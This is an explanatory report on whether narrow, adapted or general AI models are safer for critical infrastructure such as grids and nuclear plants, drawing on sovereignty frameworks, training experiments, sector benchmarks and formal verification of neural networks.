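# Narrow sovereign models versus general foundation models for critical infrastructure safety

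## What are narrow, general and sovereign models?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, nuclear plants, water works and military systems. Operators have used statistical models in these places for many years, and they now have to decide what kind of AI to add. An operator can train a model only on data from its own sector. It can take a general model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and train it further on sector data. Or it can use a general model unchanged. Some vendors and engineers favour the first option for safety, because they expect a model trained only on data about pumps or power lines to be easier to check than one trained on much of the internet.

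Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, call AI narrow when developers build it for a defined set of tasks, as Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict how proteins fold, and general-purpose when developers train it on broad data to produce flexible outputs. This report uses three more precise terms. A general model is trained on broad data and serves many unrelated tasks. A domain model is trained from scratch on data from one sector only. An adapted model is a general model trained further on one sector's data. Sellers often call adapted models "domain-specific", so they are easily confused with domain models. Any of these models is sovereign when a state or an operator controls its data, hardware, updates and weights.

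### How a model gets its skills

A neural network is a long series of calculations, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. With a large and varied body of text, this task alone teaches the model grammar, facts, some programming and much else that its developers didn't specifically intend.

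Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It costs far less than pretraining because the model has already learned most of what it needs. The model also usually keeps most of its earlier knowledge.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to its weights, which are stored in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 16. With r = 16, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can keep the correction in a separate file or add it to the base weights. For its coding model Lumen Outpost, the British company Cosine merged a LoRA into Kimi-K2.6, a general model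 with a trillion weights from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. The model card, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*, gives the aims as cleaner code and better results in less common languages.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a store of documents, such as a plant's maintenance manuals, and gives them to the model with the question. The operator can correct the store in minutes and can see which passages the model received. However, what the model learned in pretraining can still influence the answer.

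A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and retrain. Cosine could build on Kimi-K2.6 because its weights are open. An operator can run an open-weight model on air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection, and the developer cannot switch it off. Publishing the weights does not disclose the training data, so an operator may not know what text the model was trained on.

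### Three jobs for AI in a plant

How much error an operator can accept depends on the model's job. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office systems. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on using AI in these systems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use "safety" only for functional safety, which concerns physical harm to people and property.

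A safety function is the part of a plant that acts when something goes wrong, for example by closing a valve or stopping a turbine when a reading passes a fixed limit. Safety functions have traditionally used fixed logic without machine learning.

A control aid helps people or controllers run the plant but does not make the final decision. The agencies give a fictional example of a model meant to predict an industrial generator's failure 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The risk they list is that the company wastes money by replacing parts too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if staff had not kept up their ordinary inspections. The agencies warn elsewhere in the guidance that people who rely on AI can lose the ability to work without it.

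An office assistant searches manuals, drafts reports or plans work, at some distance from the machinery.

The agencies place AI uses on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from 0 (sensors and actuators) to 5 (business systems). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from lower levels. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A fair comparison of narrow and general models has to give both the same job, because a good record for a narrow model at level 2 and a poor one for a chatbot at level 5 could reflect their different work rather than the effect of narrowness.

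### Four ways to build a system for one sector

**A small network with simulator data.** Engineers run a slow physics program many thousands of times, record its inputs and outputs, and train a network, called a surrogate, to produce the same results quickly. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent surrogates can run a thousand times faster than traditional methods. What power engineers call grid foundation models are surrogates for many power networks at once, and so are domain models, despite their name. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster, is a well-known related model and one of Kerry and Mishra's examples of a domain-specific system. Its training data are reconstructions of past weather, in which a physics model fills the gaps between observations. The inputs and outputs of such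 networks are physical quantities with units and plausible ranges.

A language model can be trained only on text from one sector. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian nuclear operator, trained from scratch on one open textbook about CANDU reactors, using a single graphics processor on its own premises.

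An **adapted model** is a general model that has been trained further for one sector. *NukeLM* (2021) adapted RoBERTa, a general language model of the time, by training it on abstracts from a US database of energy research and then fine-tuning it to pick out documents about the nuclear fuel cycle. Lee and colleagues describe their reactor controller as a step toward a "domain-specific foundation model", but it is also an adapted model: they started with SmolLM2-360M, a small general language model, and trained it to write commands for control rods. A US executive order of November 2025 also calls for "domain-specific foundation models". Because the phrase can describe an adapted model, a buyer still has to ask which model, if any, the sector training started from.

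An operator can use **a general model with retrieval and access limits**, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024), an early study, tests ChatGPT on questions from the nuclear field and uses retrieval to improve its accuracy. The access limits are ordinary engineering measures. CISA and its partners advise operators to push data out of the control network so that the AI has no persistent connection into it. They also recommend keeping a person between the AI and any active control of equipment, and having conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

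An operator does not have to build any of these models itself. CISA distinguishes between procuring a finished system, developing one in house and having a vendor customise an existing one, and only in-house development gives complete control over design. One supplier may sell several of these options. Cosine, for example, offers in *Sovereign AI you control* to customise its own sovereign model, train an open-weight model further or build a new model from scratch. It presents all three as sovereign AI, although they would produce models of very different breadth.

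### Sovereignty as graded control

Perino and Canton Ferrer (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, a position paper from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reject the idea that a model either is or is not sovereign. They treat sovereignty as a degree of control that depends on the use, and they assess it along four dimensions:

- jurisdictional control, or whose law and whose government can reach the system;
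- the legality, integrity and residency of the data;
- transparency about the algorithm, the architecture, the training and the running of the model;
- operational continuity, or whether the service carries on if a supplier drops out.

They apply these across the whole stack, from chips to applications, and propose graphing an operator's dependencies with the cost and time of switching from each route to another. They see sovereignty as a capability that an institution builds up for a particular use, and think the word should not be used to label a model, a provider or a hosting location.

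*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, check its decisions against local conditions and act on them. A utility could have the first without the second if, for instance, it owned a model outright but employed nobody who could retrain it.

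None of the four Barcelona dimensions concerns how many things a model can do, and Britain's Lumen Sovereign project shows that a model's sovereignty is separate from its breadth. Cosine plans to train the model entirely in the UK, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, with backing from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme (*Building Lumen Sovereign*, 2026). Customers would run it inside their own air-gapped systems. Banks, telecoms companies and defence firms have signed up to help design it. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, attributes their interest to a shared worry about relying on AI that American companies own and control.

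Cosine plans to build a broad model. About a third of the computing time goes to software engineering, and the rest to uses that include cybersecurity testing, money-laundering investigations and the coordination of clinical trials. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls it a frontier coding model, which is a narrower description than Cosine's own. In July 2026 Cosine was still asking the public which capabilities the model should have (*Shaping UK Sovereign AI*, 2026). The model is not yet on sale. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* lists a timetable with an intermediate version with a trillion weights, early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027.

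There is some doubt about where Lumen Sovereign's weights come from. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) describes the model as built from scratch rather than fine-tuned from an open-source one. But Cosine writes of taking a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, and "upcycling" it to a larger size by continual pretraining. That normally means starting from existing weights, and Cosine's announcement does not name a starting model. If another developer did the original pretraining, Lumen Sovereign could still rate highly on jurisdiction and continuity, but it would rate lower on transparency because Cosine would be vouching for training it did not run. Lumen Outpost is already in that position because Moonshot AI did its pretraining, though customers can keep the model entirely on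 their own hardware.

For the opposite case, suppose a utility buys a pump-fault classifier from a foreign manufacturer. The classifier reads vibration, temperature and pressure and returns one of five labels. It cannot write text or code. But the manufacturer keeps the training data secret, runs the model in its own cloud and changes it without asking the utility. The utility has a narrow model and controls almost none of it. This example is invented, but CISA raises similar concerns, noting that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function and that foreign suppliers may have to obey their governments against a customer's interests.

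| | The operator or its state has control | A foreign supplier has control |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Ontario Power Generation's textbook model | Pump-fault classifier in the manufacturer's cloud |
| **Broad** | Lumen Sovereign, as planned | ChatGPT, for an operator outside the United States |

### The claim under test

Sales arguments tend to conflate narrowness with sovereignty. A typical example is *Beyond general-purpose AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the technology chief of the software company OneAdvanced. He argues, without giving measurements, that domain-specific models with curated data can offer the transparency and auditability that regulators want, and that critical services should run them within a sovereign architecture. The argument for a sovereign architecture would also apply to a general model, which gains just as much from running inside the operator's own perimeter.

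The case for narrow models is stronger when it does not rest on sovereignty. A narrow model has few skills, so there are fewer ways for it to fail or for an intruder to misuse it. Its developers know what data it was trained on, so they can say which conditions that data covers. Its inputs fall within a bounded range, so engineers can examine the whole range instead of guessing what users will type. Engineers already approve equipment in a similar way, by rating it for an operating envelope, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. If all this holds, a narrow model should be easier to verify, bound and audit than a general one.

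The four designs meet the premises to different degrees. A surrogate can satisfy all of them. A language model trained only on sector text has known data and probably few skills, but its input is free text. Anwar and colleagues' model is tiny by current standards, yet it accepts any string of up to 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows about 10^1,203 possible inputs, with no physical scale for marking the normal ones. An adapted model inherits its base model's data and, usually, many of its skills. Adding retrieval and access limits to a general model leaves the model itself as broad as before, and all the restrictions are external.

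The three verbs also need separate definitions, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

To verify a model f is to show that its outputs meet a written requirement P for every input in a stated range X, meaning that P(x, f(x)) holds for all x in X. A mathematical proof covers all of X, while a test covers only the inputs tried and supports an estimate about the rest. For the pump classifier, P might be that no reading with vibration above a certain level gets the label "healthy". An assistant that summarises operating procedures is much harder to verify, because nobody has a formula for "leaves out nothing important". Part of the difficulty with verifying general models is stating the requirement, before anyone can prove that the model meets it.

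To bound a model is to make its limits hold in practice. Verification assumes that readings fall within X, so a proof doesn't cover readings outside it, and the system must detect those and switch to a fallback. A runtime check, meaning a conventional program or solver, can also test each output before it takes effect. An operator can add both safeguards to any kind of model. Capability containment is different because it requires the model itself to be unable to do things outside its job, whereas a general model may only have learned to refuse them. How much this difference matters depends on the danger. Output checks may be enough against a wrong valve setting, but they help less against an intruder who wants to use the plant's AI to plan an attack on something else.

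An audit lets someone other than a model's builder establish what data the model learned from, which version was running, what its inputs and outputs were and, as far as possible, why it produced those outputs. CISA lists the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions as an obstacle to a proper audit, and adds that regulators may require a record of AI-driven decisions even where one is hard to produce. Having few skills and a small input range makes a model's outputs easier to explain, but doesn't help answer the other questions if the supplier keeps the records. The pump classifier could be formally verified and still leave an accident investigator with nothing to examine. A utility that runs an open-weight general model on its own machines could hand over the weights, the version history and every logged exchange, though not the pretraining data.

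## Can a useful model be trained on one sector's data alone?

Weather forecasting models and models that approximate physics simulations show that narrow training can work. But operators also want AI that reads manuals and drafts reports, and nearly all strong language models are general ones. MIT researchers Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for mathematics and code can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. This might only reflect how companies sell AI, since one broad model can serve many customers, or a network may need some broad training to become good at a narrow task. The researchers studied this question using a small artificial problem.

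### Learning a skill from its parts

In this problem, a network receives a string of bits and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones (their parity), but it is not given the positions. A few control bits at the front of the string indicate which skill the example calls for.

In a tiny version with two skills and four task bits, skill A is the parity of bits 1 and 3, and skill B is the parity of bits 2 and 4. If the task bits are 1011 and only A's control bit is on, the relevant bits are 1 and 1, so the right answer is 0, for even. If only B's is on, the relevant bits are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1, for odd. When both control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of all four bits, which is 1 because three of them are ones. A network that already has both skills can take a shortcut by taking the parity of its answers for A and B, 0 and 1, which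 is also 1.

The experiment had four simple skills, each using four of 64 task bits, and a composite skill that used all sixteen of those bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the five skills, and 27 of them learned the composite one, typically within 200 million examples. When they trained 40 networks on composite examples alone, none had learned the skill after two billion. Only a fifth of the examples in each mixed batch were composite, so the networks that succeeded learned the skill from far fewer composite examples.

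Parity is hard to learn because knowing fifteen of the sixteen bits reveals nothing about the answer, so a network that has found most of the right positions scores no better than one that has found none. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four simple parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second, which reduces a sixteen-bit problem to a four-bit one. This fits their finding that 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite skill, and took much longer to do so.

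The paper describes the task as "fairly contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks show effects this strong. It also says that in many domains, such as self-driving cars, developers can train a good model on the domain's data alone, without a large body of text. The experiment doesn't show that a narrow model needs unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history, because the extra data that helped covered only the simpler skills that make up the target skill. A sector's own data could be enough if it covers these simpler skills as well as the difficult ones.

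### Numbers and language

Numerical data often meets that condition. Engineers who build a surrogate model of a power grid can run their simulator on very small networks first, then on larger ones, and produce as many examples as their computing resources allow. The same physics governs the easy and hard cases, and the surrogate doesn't need training in language. Narrow training is therefore routine for forecasting models, fault classifiers and surrogates. The reactor controller that Lee and colleagues built is unusual because it started from a small, general-purpose language model.

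Text from one sector is harder to learn from on its own. Reactor manuals are written for readers who already know English, arithmetic and some everyday physics, so they teach little of these. If the parity result carries over to language at all, a model trained only on such manuals would have the same difficulty as the networks that saw only composite examples.

Ontario Power Generation trained a language model on one CANDU textbook. Anwar and colleagues ran it through the book 20 times on a laptop and then gave it sentence openings to continue. It produced relevant vocabulary, such as "decay reactions" and the name of the Darlington power station, but it tended to stop making sense after a few tokens. They call the output "far from fluent", and they did not run a scored test. The network has as many layers and attention heads as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web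 pages in 2019 and which can write passable paragraphs, so the shortage of text was probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Anwar and colleagues suggest, as one option, continuing the training of a small pretrained model such as GPT-2 on nuclear text, which would make it an adapted model.

One textbook is an extreme case, since a large operator has far more text. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, made a fairer comparison with 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and paper abstracts, with the code removed. They trained the same network designs from random weights and from published general weights, giving both versions the same amount of text in one set of runs and the same amount of computing in another. Training from scratch usually did much worse on both software-engineering text and general English, and was competitive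 only for small models with plenty of text.

However, the general models gained little from the extra training either. Peña and Herbold describe most of the gains as inconclusive and think good general training may already be enough for this kind of text. Software engineers write a lot on the public web, so general models have probably been trained on plenty of similar material. That may not be true of nuclear operations, where much of the documentation is proprietary. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a 2026 guide for political scientists, predicts that specialist pretraining will become less valuable as general models are trained on more text. When researchers built the specialist conflict model ConfliBERT, the best general base was BERT, which was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. A more recent general model was trained on 2 trillion.

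Some evidence suggests that one sector's data can be enough, mostly for tasks that don't involve writing. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) compares the internal vectors that models form for a text, which a small classifier can then use to label it. When the training text matched the task, a smaller domain corpus usually gave vectors about as good as those from a much larger general corpus, provided training ran long enough.

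Document search also relies on such vectors, and the nuclear industry uses a narrow language model for it. Atomic Canyon, a US start-up, trained its FERMI models on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's archive of about 53 million pages, using 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). According to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, this included training a nuclear vocabulary model from scratch, after commercial models had struggled with the industry's jargon. FERMI only finds passages, but two ORNL researchers are now trying to combine it with language models that generate text. Staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, who by one manager's estimate spend about 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, report good results. However, ORNL gives no accuracy figures, and the praise comes from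 the developer and its customer.

Developers can also add sector data to broad pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this with 300 million tokens each of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. When one of these datasets made up 1–5% of the pretraining text and was used again for fine-tuning, the model performed better in that domain and forgot less of its general knowledge than with fine-tuning alone. On proofs, a model with one billion weights outperformed a three-billion-weight model that had not seen the domain during pretraining. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the smaller model closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes. This method is promising for a utility with unusual documents, but it still produces a general model, because at least 95% of the pretraining text is general.

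### Cutting a small model out of a large one

An operator could also start with a general model and try to remove what the job does not need. Michaud and colleagues compared three ways of getting a small model that predicts Python code:

- **Pruning** deletes parts of a trained network and then retrains the rest briefly to repair the damage. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion weights.
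- **Distillation** trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each next token. The larger model here had eight billion weights.
- **Training from scratch** used the Python files alone.

For a given model size and amount of Python text, pruning did substantially better than the other two. The comparison leaves out the cost of Meta's original pretraining, which an operator who downloads the weights doesn't pay either. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

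They estimated how much each part of the model contributed to predicting Python and removed the parts that contributed least. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well. In one case, the carefully pruned model got back to the original's average prediction error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301. The model's ability with Python doesn't seem to be stored in particular parts that an engineer could keep while deleting the rest.

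Shrinking a general model may not make it safer, because unwanted skills can survive. In the parity networks, after the neurons that one skill did not need were deleted, a little retraining often brought back an unrelated skill. Further training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero did remove the unrelated skill. Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test what else their pruned Python models could still do, so those models may not be much narrower than the original. Filtering the training data is another way to keep skills out, and the evidence on it is separate.

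They also raise a more basic question about what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer the useful ones to a small model without losing performance. If its ability comes from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow model might always be weaker. Their experiments don't show which is the case.

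### Specialised models against frontier models

Some tests favour specialised models. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) compared a model specialised in finding security flaws with six frontier models, the most capable general models available to them. Each model had to identify which of 150 pieces of code were vulnerable and what kind of weakness they had. The specialised model had a precision of 0.904, meaning that about 90% of its alarms were correct, against 0.853 for OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best of the frontier models. It raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless code, against 15.3%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found, was 0.873 against 0.833.

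SuperIntel built the winning model, and its employees wrote the paper. The company made the model by further training an unnamed open-source one with 80 billion weights, rather than training from scratch. It found 66 real flaws to Codex's 64 and raised 7 false alarms to Codex's 11, a lead of six answers out of 150 that could be due to chance. SuperIntel trained it to answer "harmless" when in doubt, and it missed 12 of the 78 flaws. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only six but raised 31 false alarms. A plant checking its own control software might prefer extra false alarms to missed flaws.

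Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a general model can make up much of the difference with better instructions. Claude looked for 118 known flaws in five test applications. It found 17 with a simple request, 36 with professional security tools and 83 when it also had a detailed testing procedure for each type of flaw. (These counts come from the results table; the paper's text gives lower percentages for the first two set-ups.) In a more heavily scripted version, SuperIntel's models and Claude confirmed similar numbers of flaws.

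Dahiya and colleagues tried to include two newer Anthropic models, Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but the requests were refused as a possible cybersecurity risk. The study therefore has no results for them or for any model released later.

In nuclear power, the most detailed recent test is of an adapted general model. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested language models on 14 past papers of the US reactor fundamentals exam, in which human candidates need 80% to pass. They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight general model from Google, on 3,577 other exam questions, with explanations of the answers written by Gemini 3 Flash, another general model. They also tried retrieval from government training handbooks.

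| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Correct answers | Papers passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.9% | 0 |
| With retrieval | 62.3% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 79.8% | 8 |

Sector training clearly helped, and the final model can run on one workstation without a network connection. But there were also signs that fine-tuning hurt performance on some questions. On questions with a diagram, accuracy without retrieval fell from 71.3% to 65.4% after fine-tuning, although there were only 136 such questions and the drop is within the margin of error. On one exam paper from 2015, the fine-tuned versions without retrieval and with the retrieval shown in the table scored about 11 points below their own averages, while the unchanged model scored only about 4 points below its own. Hwang and colleagues think the training questions covered some of that paper's topics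 poorly, and they warn that users of a deployed model would get no warning of such a gap. Some exam questions were also reworded versions of training questions, which may have raised the scores slightly. The study did not test a frontier model, so it can't show whether one would have passed without sector training.

*NuclearQAv2* has the opposite gap because it tests general models but no specialised ones. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave nine models 1,239 short questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 78.9% correctly, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, answered 79.2%. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored 62.4% and 35.5%. The differences were largest on calculations, where gpt-oss-120B scored 79.1% and Mistral 7B only 3.1%. On this test, an operator could run gpt-oss-120B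 on its own hardware with no loss of accuracy, but choosing a small model could reduce accuracy a lot. The scores are not comparable with those on the licensing exam because the questions are different.

Results for power grids depend heavily on how narrow the task is. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), a small general model fine-tuned on 1,680 examples beat two broader-purpose language models at one task, editing the computer model of a distribution network. The unspecialised models handled a range of domains better. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 kinds of engineering task, including power flow and protection, and used programs to check their work. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum and a smaller open model scored lower, but the checking programs are simplified substitutes for full simulators. *ProOPF* (2026) tested language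 models on the mathematical problem of choosing how to run a grid's generators within the grid's physical limits. The models could change a number when the request stated it, but struggled when they had to infer the number or restructure the problem. The paper concludes that they need training in the domain.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the electricity industry, has the broadest set of questions. EPRI says 94 experts wrote and reviewed them across 35 areas of power engineering. In the slides for EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), nine general models score 76–86% on multiple-choice questions, but four leading models score only 52–67% on short-answer questions, even with web search. EPRI (2026) later reported scores of about 46–71% for the top models on expert-level questions. These scores leave plenty of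 room for a specialised model to do better, and EPRI is developing one, the Energy DSM, a language model trained on power-sector data. In July 2026, EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* still listed a comparison between the Energy DSM and the general models as future work.

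## What can be proved about a narrow model?

Domain models do best on numerical tasks, such as imitating the physics of a power grid. For some of these models, engineers can use formal verification to prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes formal verification as well established in industry for conventional safety-critical software, which has to pass strict certification. Its use on neural networks is newer. A network with continuous inputs has more possible inputs than anyone can try, and Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, consider traditional testing insufficient for such models.

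### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a toy network takes two pressure readings, x1 and x2, on a scale where 1 is normal. Both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 2).

Each max is one unit of the network. When the expression inside is positive, the unit is on and outputs that value. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 0.3.

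The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 2 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so each unit gives at most 0.2 and their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. The two units can't both reach 0.2 at once, because the difference unit reaches it only when x2 is 0.9 and the sum unit only when x2 is 1.1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that x2 is the same number in both expressions.

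A more careful method splits the problem into cases by which units are on. In each case, y is a linear function, so its maximum is easy to find.

| Difference unit | Sum unit | y equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x1 − 2 | 0.2 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 2 | 0.2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every allowed pair of readings, so the true maximum is 0.2 and the requirement holds.

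A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or an input that breaks the property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, while splitting into cases is both sound and complete.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because a network with k units has up to 2^k cases to check, which means 1,024 for ten units and more than 10^67 for 225. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle to verifying larger networks.

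Current tools avoid most of the cases by using better bounds first. For a unit whose input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing both units in the example with their lines gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x1 + x2 − 2) + 0.1 = x1 − 0.8.

This time x2 cancels out, and since x1 is at most 1.1, y is at most 0.3, which proves the requirement without any splitting. A stricter requirement, such as y ≤ 0.25, would still need splitting. Branch-and-bound tools follow this approach and split only where the lines are too loose. They can handle far more units than a full list of cases would allow, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

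### Aircraft and power grids

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used networks with about 13,000 weights and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Engineers could write down what the advice should be in many situations. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must not cross a set threshold. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to, and used it to verify properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

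Power engineers have worked on a harder problem, optimal power flow: finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking the grid's physical limits. Conventional solvers are slow, so researchers train faster models to approximate them. The limits on voltages, generators and lines already exist as equations, so researchers don't have to invent a requirement.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, gave the first provable worst-case guarantees for such networks, on grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect). They turned each network into an optimisation problem in which a variable b records whether a unit is on (1) or off (0). For a unit with input z, output h, and z between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

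h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting b to 0 forces h to equal 0. A standard solver can then search for the input that causes the largest violation.

The proved worst cases were up to ten times as large as those ordinary sampling had found. They also appeared at the edges of the input range, as in the toy example, where y reaches 0.2 only when x1 is at its upper limit. Venzke and colleagues could therefore improve the guarantees by training a network on a wider range than they certified. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) then built the grid's equations into training, which reduced the worst-case violations on a simplified version of the problem.

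Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved on to the full nonlinear problem and to grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units. They trained some networks normally and others with a penalty on a quickly computed upper bound on the worst violation. Both kinds had to cover every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The results below are for networks that predict the voltage at every bus of the largest grid. Violations are in "per unit", or multiples of a reference value (for voltage, the nominal voltage).

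| 793-bus grid | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest violation of a generator's power limit in 5,000 tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proved ceiling on that violation | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Proved ceiling on voltage violations | 53 | 0.35 |
| Proved ceiling on line-flow violations | 38.33 | 2.12 |
| Accuracy in matching real-power demand at individual buses | 89.5% | 84.9% |

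On the generator limits, the two networks look the same in testing, but the proved upper bounds on their worst cases differ by a factor of about 800. The verifier ran for at most 300 seconds and its bounds were loose, so the true worst case could be anywhere between 0.75 and 3,820 for one network and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the other. The penalty made training take 1.42 times as long and reduced accuracy at some individual buses.

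Giraud and colleagues say they verified all the operational constraints. They computed a proved ceiling for every type of violation, but few of those ceilings are zero, so the proofs do not rule out most types of violation. The ceiling for line flows on the 57-bus grid is zero, which means the network never exceeds a line's limit there. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage ceiling of 0.35 means that voltage could pass its limit by up to 35% of nominal, and they accept that this may be too much for wide deployment. They argue that the generator violations matter less because other software can clamp a generator's setting to its permitted range. Software cannot clamp a line flow or the voltage at a distant bus in this way.

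The choice of outputs also affects what engineers can prove. Giraud and colleagues built a second type of network that predicts only the generator settings and uses a conventional solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state. This design always meets demand exactly, which the voltage networks don't. However, the solver works by repeated approximation, which the verification tools can't analyze, so the proofs cover only the generator settings. In tests on the 300-bus grid, these networks overloaded lines by up to 1.77 per unit, and there is no proved upper limit on the overload.

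An operator can get a stronger guarantee by accepting a narrower range of operating conditions. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the load range towards a single level of 80%, nearly all the proved violations of the generator-only networks fell close to zero. The voltage networks still had substantial proved violations, because the tools have to reconstruct power and line flows from voltages through nonlinear equations, which keeps the bounds loose.

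### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems. The networks being verified vary greatly in size.

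| Network | Weights | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right across whole regions of distance and speed |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Violations stay within a tolerance when demand shifts from a known case |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings |
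| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A slight change to a picture doesn't change its label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Altering chosen pixels doesn't change the label |

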